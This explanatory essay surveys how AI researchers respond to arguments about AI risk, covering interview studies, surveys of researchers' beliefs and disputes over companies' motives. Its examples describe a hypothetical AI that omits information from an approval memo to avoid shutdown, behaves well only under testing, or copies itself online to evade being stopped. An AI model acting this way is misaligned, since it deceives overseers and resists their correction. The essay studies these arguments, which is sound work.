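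The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were more like debates than questionnaires, since Gates answered objections as they came up. After some general questions, Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive.

Gates illustrated the alignment problem with a scenario in which somebody tells an AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates pointed out that researchers struggle to turn human values into mathematics that a machine can optimise, then asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

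Gates illustrated what they called instrumental incentives with an AI that needs human approval for its big plans and has to submit a one-page memo. The AI notices that people shut it down when the memo contains certain information, so it leaves that information out. Gates stressed that nobody had built self-preservation into this AI. They then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

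Neither version is a caricature. The memo story sets Russell's coffee robot example in an office and keeps its goal, causal fact and inference. But each question combines a claim about how AI will behave with a claim about danger, and a person can accept one without the other. When Gates asked the Stanford audience the second question, somebody typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger."

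### How many accepted the arguments

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument called it valid, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the instrumental-incentives argument. But 58 also called the alignment argument invalid at some point, and 51 called the instrumental-incentives argument invalid, so at least 18 and 15 people respectively said both. One member of Gates's team sorted most of the answers, and nobody systematically checked the sorting. The figures are reliable enough to show that these researchers were split, but not to support a claim about a majority.

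In June 2022, before the analysis was complete, Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about instrumental incentives than about alignment. The final counts show almost no difference between the two. This result differs from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which researchers took seriously the difficulty of specifying objectives but doubted that advanced systems would take actions to attain power. The wording may explain why, since AI Impacts' respondents judged only a phrase about power, while Gates's interviewees heard a story in which hiding information from the boss was an obvious way for the AI to reach its goal.

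Most interviewees (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard the term. These 30 apparently found the argument plausible without long familiarity with the subject or with the community that worries about it.

Researchers used the familiar shorthand less in the interviews than one might expect. Gates's team recorded only six people mentioning paperclips, though it didn't track such remarks systematically. Gates said researchers very commonly expressed frustration with the public's fears and insisted that "this is not a Terminator situation". As with the washing machine answer in the UCL survey, they were rejecting a story that the argument's defenders also reject.

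Disbelief in AGI was a bigger obstacle. About 75% of interviewees said at some point that humanity would build it, but only a third of those expected it within 50 years, and 22% of all interviewees said it would never happen. Gates concludes in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022) that expecting AGI is roughly a prerequisite for worrying about it. Some doubters gave reasons that look weaker now, such as that progress was too slow. Others thought that human creativity or biology was special, or that a machine would need a body.

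The researchers who accepted both arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities and to have more influential publications. The correlation with university rank was moderate (magnitude 0.37, among 67 people), and Gates warns that they did not correct for testing many correlations. Still, the result doesn't fit the suspicion that only marginal figures in the field find the arguments persuasive. Gates also found differences between subfields, but considered those data too chaotic to trust.

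### Which objections answer the argument?

Many interviewees who rejected the arguments gave reasons that addressed them. Others changed the subject, sometimes to something they considered more important. The table sorts some of the objections Gates heard.

| Objection | Does it answer the argument? | Gates's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will solve alignment in the normal course of progress | Yes. It grants the problem and denies that it will last | That depends on who builds the systems and what their goals are |
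| Developers will test systems before using them | Yes, unless a system can behave well only during tests | An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown may undermine this |
| People have alignment problems with each other too | Partly. It suggests a limit on the harm, but assumes that AI will be no more powerful than people | Most people have little power, and people resemble each other more than they would resemble an AI |
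| People can physically stop the AI | Yes | It might anticipate this and copy itself to the internet |
| Nobody needs to tell the AI that it can be shut down | Yes. It removes the causal fact the AI needs | An AI that acts in the world would work it out |
| AI will not become conscious | No. Neither argument mentions consciousness | The danger exists without it |
| Nobody can predict how future systems will fail | No. It concerns when to start work | Reasonable if AGI is 300 years away, but it may be much closer |

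The two most common objections to instrumental incentives among Gates's interviewees were that designers would not give an AI an objective that created such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would oversee it. Yann LeCun had made both points in 2019. The interviewees were responding to a fair statement of the argument, so a caricature can't explain why they raised these objections.

The objection "We won't design it that way" works only if designers know which designs avoid the problem. The off-switch game describes one such design, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, but few interviewees probably had a particular design in mind. Relying on overseers is difficult too, because Gates's AI gets its way by controlling what its overseers read. Gates thought some form of oversight was key but doubted that having a person watch the AI would be enough.

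Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse, and 11 said AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Gates thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interview period, had influenced some of these answers. A researcher could accept every step of the memo story and still think nuclear war deserved more attention at the time. Another common objection, that alignment doesn't need to be perfect, does address the argument itself, because anyone making it has to explain why a small mismatch between an AI's goals and ours would be disastrous.

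### Two interviewees

The transcripts show how one person can mix objections of both kinds. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist "completely" agrees with the alignment argument, saying that no society or company could agree on an objective. Gates had raised a different problem, that a machine could fail to do what even a single person wants. When Gates points this out, the interviewee agrees again and adds that researchers are nowhere near understanding how their systems work.

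On shutdown, the neuroscientist first criticises the example, calling it "pretty ridiculous" that a robot chief executive would maximise profit instead of happiness. But the argument doesn't depend on profit, because an AI can't maximise happiness while switched off either. The neuroscientist then concedes that simple objectives have pathological consequences in complex systems, and cites Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. That concession supports the alignment argument but doesn't answer the one about shutdown.

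This person thought such failures would be far worse in a general AI than in an image classifier. But they expected general AI to be more than 50 years away, considered climate change, pandemics and nuclear war more likely causes of collapse, and didn't think their own field contributed to the problem. They said they would work on existential risk only if they had evidence that it was developing within a few years.

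Another interviewee, known as 7ujun, questioned whether a system like GPT-3 could pursue a goal at all. In a passage that commenters quote under Gates's post, 7ujun said that GPT-3 had learned from text by countless people, so it had something like many personalities. 7ujun asked how far the others would interfere if one of them wanted to kill all humans. One commenter took this as a reply to people who fear that GPT-3 will "wake up" like Skynet.

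The point also matters to the full argument, which depends on AI systems pursuing goals consistently. The same commenter replied that an AI chief executive would try to be coherent, and that developers would make systems more coherent to make them more capable. By 2025, researchers were discussing AI agents that completed software tasks lasting an hour or two, so 7ujun's objection was weaker than in 2022.

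### What the interviewees remembered

Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed, or in which direction. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some sceptics may have become more worried, and others may have become clearer about why they disagreed. None of the 12 who took new action had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

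There was no comparison group, and the person who asked about the effect had also tried to produce it. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares interviewing to therapy and suggests that the relationship between interviewer and interviewee affects openness, regardless of how good the arguments are. The 51% figure is evidence that a friendly hour of debate can be memorable. Separating the effect of the argument from the effect of the interviewer requires experiments, such as later tests of reading material.

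### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Gates did not report the views of the interviewees from OpenAI and DeepMind separately, but mentioned that they had heard of alignment. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) separated lab staff from others in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies, among which the team counted Meta and xAI, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

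Field and colleagues covered a narrower subject than Gates did. They asked about AI systems that do AI research and about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one until the process can run without people. Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

That figure cannot be compared with the 3% in the UCL survey who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The interviewer asked about the risk after a long conversation about the technology that might cause it. Fifteen participants came from relevant papers and workshops, and the other ten from professional contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues looked for people who would disagree, but a sample of people who study or build self-improving AI will contain many who think it important.

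In 18 interviews, participants said automated research would amplify other dangers. A researcher at a frontier lab called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the detailed results record it in only six interviews. One former lab researcher worried that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the technology.

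None of these reasons requires a machine that hates people or even disobeys them. They are closer to the arguments about speed and human power in AI Impacts' list of ten than to Russell's coffee robot. Refuting the Terminator scenario, or even Russell's argument, would not answer most of them.

Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth. Participants pointed to limited computing power and data, and many thought AI would find it harder to choose good research ideas than to carry them out. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and a frontier-lab researcher who complained about an "all or nothing view" of something that was happening gradually.

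Participants' concern did not lead them to support bans. They disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. Several thought any precise threshold would miss the real danger or soon look silly. Almost all favoured more transparency.

### Talking about it at work

The labs and the universities differed most clearly in how freely people could discuss recursive improvement. All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed it at work. One said that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who didn't believe in AGI had these discussions, whereas academics feared losing funding.

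Academics described academia in similar terms. A PhD student said that anyone who raised such themes risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even thought about the problem.

These remarks suggest that silence about self-improving AI in a university department is poor evidence of what its members think, because outsiders can't tell a researcher who keeps quiet to protect a grant from one who finds the idea absurd. The remarks concern self-improving AI, so they don't show that academics are afraid to discuss AI risk in general.

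Participants offered competing explanations for the divide. A former lab researcher emphasised that people inside the labs had watched systems improve every two years while earlier objections "just turned out to be false". Others said that "deep believers" leave academia to join frontier labs, which would fill the labs with believers even if working there changed nobody's mind. Sceptical participants added that labs answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do.

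Commercial incentives explain lab researchers' confidence better than their fear. A company sounds more valuable when it tells investors that AI will soon do its own research. A researcher who anonymously tells an interviewer that this is among the most severe risks does less for the share price, though the warning also implies that the product is powerful. Academics have their own incentives, since peer review rewards criticism and the field has a long history of broken promises, so we can't judge which side is right from incentives alone.

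Field and colleagues' interviewees also described differences between countries. A professor from China said that people there considered an intelligence explosion unlikely or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted profitable applications. European participants reported similar scepticism. The "lab culture" described in these interviews may therefore partly be Silicon Valley culture.

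Seven current employees cannot represent the thousands who work at frontier labs. Field alone developed the categories for the interviews, and the team used Claude, a model made by one of the companies concerned, to classify participants' positions for its charts. The interviews predate the public statements that lab staff made in 2026.

### What the founders said

The openness that lab staff described in 2025 goes back to the founding of the companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind required Google to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of buying the company.

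The founders also knew the argument from the people who first made it. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Legg and Demis Hassabis found their investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky helped start. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, its co-founder Sam Altman wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being the "inherently evil sci-fi version", because it might use resources people need while pursuing some other goal. This is a fair summary of instrumental convergence. Altman also recommended Bostrom's book.

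These founders had heard more than a caricature of the case against AI, and emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest they built it because they worried about who would control it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other co-founders, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and worried that Musk might gain that kind of control.

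The best-known story from this period is about Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. As Musk tells it, he argued at a party that AI might replace humanity, and Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk included the story in his lawsuit against OpenAI. If it is accurate, Page understood the argument and accepted that machines might replace humans, but was less troubled by this than Musk was.

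Max Tegmark, who says he heard Musk and Page argue, gave a similar account in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, so Musk did not invent the story for the lawsuit. But Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to a birthday party in 2013, and the New York Times dates it to one in 2015. Page's version is missing, and Musk had an interest in presenting himself as humanity's defender. The emails are better evidence than these recollections because they were written at the time, although lawyers on each side chose which ones to highlight.

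Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with many current and former OpenAI employees, describes a conflict among the staff between "Doomers", who feared catastrophe, and "Boomers", who wanted to move faster. In 2023, according to a researcher who was there, Sutskever told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. People tend to remember and repeat the strangest things a colleague says, so a history built from interviews may make a workplace sound more feverish than it usually was.

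### A critical view from outside

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation of how these beliefs spread. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, which sustains itself by both recruiting members and producing knowledge. They examine its career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Members have moved into companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people who may not know where those ideas came from.

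The two interview projects fit this description rather well. Gates belongs to the alignment community and published the results with advice for people trying to expand it. A programme that trains AI safety researchers funded Field's study. In both cases, people who already take the risk seriously chose the questions. This doesn't make their counts wrong, and both projects published findings inconvenient for the community, such as the many objections to its arguments.

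Ahmed and colleagues' analysis can explain why an argument became influential, but it does not show that the argument is mistaken. A belief that spread through friendships and grants may still be correct. The same applies to the professor's remark about academic scepticism, since doubts that spread through peer review may also be correct.

Some people in AI safety share part of the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts what mistakes their movement had made. They had no consensus, but common answers included being too insular, relying too much on theoretical argument and putting people off with "weird or extreme views". Some also blamed the movement for supporting the leading AGI companies and so contributing to a race between them.

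## Do researchers describe each other's views accurately?

The academics Field and colleagues interviewed described their peers' scepticism with some confidence, but they were relying on impressions. Most people get their impression of what their profession believes from talks, social media and conversations over lunch. They then act on it, for instance by keeping quiet about opinions they think are unpopular.

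### How a group can misjudge itself

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers privately think, feel or do. Floyd Allport introduced the idea about a century ago, as Miller (2023) recounts in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*. In a well-known example, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that students were on average less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed other students to be. Students could see their peers drinking but could rarely see this discomfort.

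Reed College's *What is Pluralistic Ignorance?* describes a simple test in which everyone in a group gives their own opinion and guesses the group's. If the average opinion and the average guess differ significantly, the group has misjudged itself. The test needs a representative sample, which surveys of AI researchers seldom have.

A visible caricature of AI risk could produce this kind of error. Suppose that most members of a university department see some chance of an AI catastrophe but have never mentioned it to each other. They have all heard an investor compare AI to a toaster and seen a headline saying that everyone will die. A mildly worried member may conclude that her serious colleagues agree with the investor, and stay quiet to avoid sounding like the headline. Her colleagues then take her silence as a sign that nobody serious is worried. If most members were instead sceptics who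 kept quiet, and only worried people raised the subject, the same process would make worry look more common than it is.

Some academics do hold back for fear of ridicule, so part of this mechanism exists. Whether researchers also misjudge each other's views has to be measured. Averages can hide mistakes, because people also tend to assume that others agree with them (the false consensus effect). If worried researchers overestimate their colleagues' concern and sceptics underestimate it, the average guess may be right even though few individual guesses are.

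### What language researchers guessed in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the test on researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They took the idea from David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their fellow philosophers and suspected that the profession's received wisdom might reflect only "what most people think most people think".

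The survey ran in May and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed it, Michael and colleagues analysed answers from the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These were about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion. Respondents agreed or disagreed with each statement on a four-point scale that had no neutral option. They then guessed what share of qualifying researchers would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The table gives some results from the version that Michael and colleagues published in 2023.

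| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
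| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world in future | 87% | 71% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |

On average, respondents came within a percentage point when guessing the share who thought a catastrophe plausible. This is evidence that NLP researchers in 2022 were not hiding a common worry from one another, or imagining one that didn't exist.

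The match is less impressive than it looks. Michael and colleagues scored each guess as the midpoint of its range, so if everyone had correctly chosen 20–40%, the average guess would have been 30%. An average of 37% means a good many people guessed too high. Across the whole survey, individual guesses were off by roughly 20 percentage points, and respondents who felt completely confident did a little worse than those who felt slightly confident. People with no idea also tend to guess near the middle, where the true answers about AGI happened to be.

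Respondents' largest error was about scaling: they thought nearly half their colleagues believed that existing techniques would solve practically everything if scaled up enough, but only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues expected the field to do good. Michael and colleagues suggest that enthusiasts for scale and pessimists about the field's effects may both have been over-represented in public discussion. If so, respondents were judging their field by its most vocal members, as the caricature hypothesis would predict. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that respondents would also make both errors if they guessed near 50% when unsure.

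Almost three-quarters of the respondents were academics, and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Many had heard of the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues did not report results for frontier-lab staff separately. Since the survey, newspapers have started using the term "P(doom)", and the heads of the leading labs have signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so researchers' beliefs and their guesses about each other's beliefs may have changed a great deal.

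The survey also asked only how many colleagues agreed, not why. A respondent could have guessed 36% exactly and still thought all those colleagues feared Skynet. Respondents' comments suggest they were imagining quite different disasters, including an AI failure that leads to a weapons launch.

### Worried researchers misjudge their own community

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, asked similar paired questions of people who mostly take AI risk seriously. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists ("EAs"). Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale, first giving their own view and later estimating the view of their community as a whole.

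The alignment researchers were good at guessing which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but worse on questions related to the community's reputation for gloom. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also expected their colleagues to see safety research as incompatible with work that makes AI more capable, but most did not. They underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, although respondents generally agreed that the field was not on track to solve the problem.

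In all of these errors, the alignment researchers imagined their typical colleague as closer to the popular image of a doomer than the survey respondents were. So sceptics are not the only people with a distorted picture of worried researchers.

The effective altruists made a similar mistake. They predicted that their community would rate AI and other existential risks 4.43 out of 5 as promising causes, on a scale starting at 1, but the average was 3.84. They expected these causes to rank highest, whereas respondents preferred causes such as global health and animal welfare.

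AE Studio's method probably exaggerates some of the gaps between predicted and actual views, because each respondent had to give a single rating for the whole community. If 60% of a group lean towards a claim, every well-informed member should answer that the group leans towards it, and a chart would then show 100% beside 60%. But this can't explain the results on AGI timelines and capabilities research, where alignment researchers expected the community to lean one way and it leaned the other.

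AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible one. A reader who quit the questionnaire partway through expected the sample to be mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers in the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had done it for more than a year, and at least one worked at each of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. These figures show that the respondents were real alignment researchers, but not that they were typical, and they are very little evidence about frontier labs.

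AE Studio and a critic disagreed on the EA Forum about whether the surveys' result for effective altruists fitted earlier findings. The critic had found in 2020 that the most engaged members prioritized causes concerned with the long-term future. AE Studio answered that nearly everyone in its sample was highly engaged, and that their predictions of the community's views were closer to the 2020 finding than their own opinions were. If both surveys are right, members may have been describing their movement as it was four years earlier.

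People who follow AI risk closely can hold incompatible beliefs about what researchers think. One had predicted that over 80% of safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and three research institutes would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports that when a 2021 survey put a similar question to people in those organisations, 11 of the 19 technical safety and strategy researchers gave more than 10%. A reader in the companion thread, *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, expected a median of only 5% from everyone outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two guesses could not both have been right, although 19 people are too few to settle what the field thought.

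More recent polls have not settled whether researchers describe each other's views accurately. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that people the organisers talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands. Respondents give their own views but are not asked to guess other people's. The results also depend on who counts as a member of the community. An earlier round, CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, used a panel of 14 researchers, and a reader pointed out that about five of them worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of digital minds.

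*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, conducted in May 2024, of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers estimated when AI systems would have subjective experience and guessed what others would answer. Their guesses tended to be earlier than the true medians, much as alignment researchers had thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than those colleagues did. But in one of the two versions of the question, researchers guessed their own group's timeline accurately.

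The risk argument doesn't depend on consciousness, as its defenders often point out, but they would be wrong to claim that experts see no link between consciousness and danger. In the same survey, 46% of the researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only a quarter disagreed.

### Doomers, deniers and people who are paid to think so

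Labels make such mistakes easier. "Doomer" meant someone who expected oil shortages to end industrial civilisation before it meant someone worried about AI. It suggests a person who is sure of disaster and probably dislikes technology. In the NLP survey, 32% of the respondents who expected their field to do good in future also thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. Since 87% of all respondents expected the field to do good, most of those who thought a catastrophe plausible must have been optimistic about their field.

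"Accelerationist" usually refers to e/acc, an online movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible, but people also use it for anyone who builds advanced AI or opposes a particular regulation. More than 60% of AE Studio's alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, yet as a group they rejected the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might also make AI more capable. Someone who holds both views could be called a doomer for the first and an accelerationist for the second.

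People who worry about AI risk also have labels for sceptics. One of them, "denier", is borrowed from the dispute about climate change, where the great majority of climate scientists agree on the basic facts. Surveys of AI researchers have found no such consensus about the risk of human extinction from AI.

Another accusation is that AI researchers fit the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. This may be true of some, but it is a poor description of Yann LeCun, who clearly understood the coffee robot argument. The accusation also does not explain why some people whose salaries depend on building frontier AI worry about it.

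In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen divided people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that gained from the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and the bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. Andreessen's bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He also called the AI risk movement a cult and described people employed to study AI safety as "paid to be doomers".

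The word "cult" is an exaggeration, though some AI safety experts have themselves complained that their movement is insular. But some people find the arguments plausible without belonging to that community. In Gates's interviews, more than half of the researchers who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment.

### Are the warnings good for business?

The accusation against the companies is better supported by evidence than the insults are. Critics suspect that the warnings are hype, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. They also suspect that the companies want regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it and uses the rules to keep competitors out. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of American airlines and the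 Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that argued for slowing AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A rule that kept AI companies in their current positions would benefit whichever company was ahead.

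Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar position, calling President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both critics can accuse the industry of self-interest without denying the risk.

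David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, drew a different conclusion. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted to discipline AI developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, rather than government approval. His demand is a shrewd test of sincerity, because a company that believes its own warnings could act on them today. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by others, and a chief executive who fears that has an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A request for regulation therefore doesn't show whether an executive is sincere, because a cynical one would make it too.

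In October, Sacks objected to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classified any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as "frontier". In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but legislators could raise it over time, whatever Anthropic's reasons for proposing it.

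The history of the argument is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the danger as marketing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about controlling machines decades before companies sold chatbots, and Sam Altman wrote about the danger before OpenAI existed. But a sincere belief can become commercially useful later, so this history doesn't show that the companies' present warnings are free of self-interest.

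Many worried people also have no AI model to sell. Most respondents to the NLP survey were academics, and more than a third of all respondents thought a nuclear-scale catastrophe was plausible. Some academics receive money to study AI safety, but that doesn't give them a stake in Anthropic's share price. If the warnings were only for investors, we would expect lab staff to be unworried in private. But some of the seven current lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed anonymously described serious worries, though such a small sample is weak evidence about the labs as a whole.

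A simpler but less convincing defence is that no sensible company advertises by saying its product might kill everyone. The companies mostly warn about future systems, so a customer can believe the warnings and still buy today's model to write software. The warnings may even help the company by suggesting that it is both powerful and responsible.

The word "hype" also implies that companies exaggerate what AI can do. The past few years have provided evidence against that, most obviously in mathematics. AI systems are now so powerful that it is harder to believe companies call them powerful only to raise money, but this doesn't make the companies' forecasts of danger correct.

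### What a motive can show

Even if an executive talked about extinction purely to raise the company's value, that would not affect Russell's coffee robot argument. People can check whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows without knowing who is speaking.

A motive does matter when the speaker asks to be trusted, for instance about unpublished tests. Probability theory shows how much it matters. The odds that a danger is real, after someone has warned of it, are

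odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't).

Suppose a listener initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If an honest expert would warn of it 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. If a company would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because the warning is profitable, the estimate should stay at 10%.

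A strong enough motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. The estimate would fall below 10% only if the company were less likely to warn when the danger was real. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Andreessen invests in AI companies and LeCun spent years working for one, which is a reason not to take their word that AI is safe, but not a reason to think it is dangerous.

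Self-interest is more directly relevant to who should write the rules. A person can fully accept Amodei's argument and, for that reason, not want one company to control the technology. Karpf comes close to this view when he recommends taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

### Could they pass for each other?

The surveys tested whether researchers know how many of their colleagues hold a view. In 2011, Bryan Caplan, the economist who struggled with Yudkowsky's list of premises, proposed the ideological Turing test to check whether people understand the view itself. In this test, a person tries to pass as a believer in an ideology they reject. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a page on LessWrong, quotes Caplan's design. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then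 vote on who wasn't a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

Passing the test requires giving the reasons that real believers give, including the bad ones, whereas a steelman may be an argument that nobody holds. Believers also judge the imitation, so the impostor can't just declare it fair.

To test this on AI risk, a sceptic would pose as a worried researcher and answer questions from real ones, and a worried researcher would do the same among sceptics. Judges would probably catch a sceptic who said the machine would "come alive", the view Andreessen implies worried researchers hold when he compares AI to a toaster. They would also catch a worried researcher who insisted that computers only do what people tell them, if the real sceptics were saying, as LeCun does, that engineers can correct a bad objective before it does much harm.

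The 2019 Facebook argument came fairly close to such a test, although everyone knew the identities of the people arguing. Defenders of the coffee robot argument would probably have accepted LeCun's summary of it, but they would have rejected the version in the article he and Anthony Zador had just published, because it attributed the danger to a drive to dominate. LeCun could evidently produce a fair version and a caricature within days, so a published caricature doesn't prove that its author misunderstood the argument.

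Caplan's hour of questions is important to the design because a short written statement is much easier to fake, and an AI system can now write a convincing one for either side. Follow-up questions, such as what evidence would change the person's mind, make it harder to pass by repeating a few familiar phrases.

The organisers would also have to choose which sceptics to use as judges. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell took the same side in the Munk Debate for conflicting reasons, so either might find a perfect imitation of the other unconvincing.

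## Does learning the full argument change researchers' minds?

Yann LeCun could state the coffee robot argument fairly and still reject it, but he had debated its defenders in public. Most researchers have not, and some may know only the version from films. If caricatures are why they aren't worried, researchers who know the full argument should be more worried than those who don't, and teaching it to those who don't should change some minds. Several studies bear on these predictions, though most are small and hardly any participants worked at frontier labs.

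### What 111 experts had heard of

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew eight technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. Field, who later led the interviews with current and former lab staff, had emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The others were PhD students, a few LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research. Field doesn't report how many worked at frontier labs. The responses date from no earlier than June 2024, when one of the texts in the survey came out.

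The table shows how well respondents knew the four terms from AI safety.

| Term | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

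The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. So at least 37% had heard of it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for adjusting a model to minimise its average error on its training data, though some of them probably do this every week.

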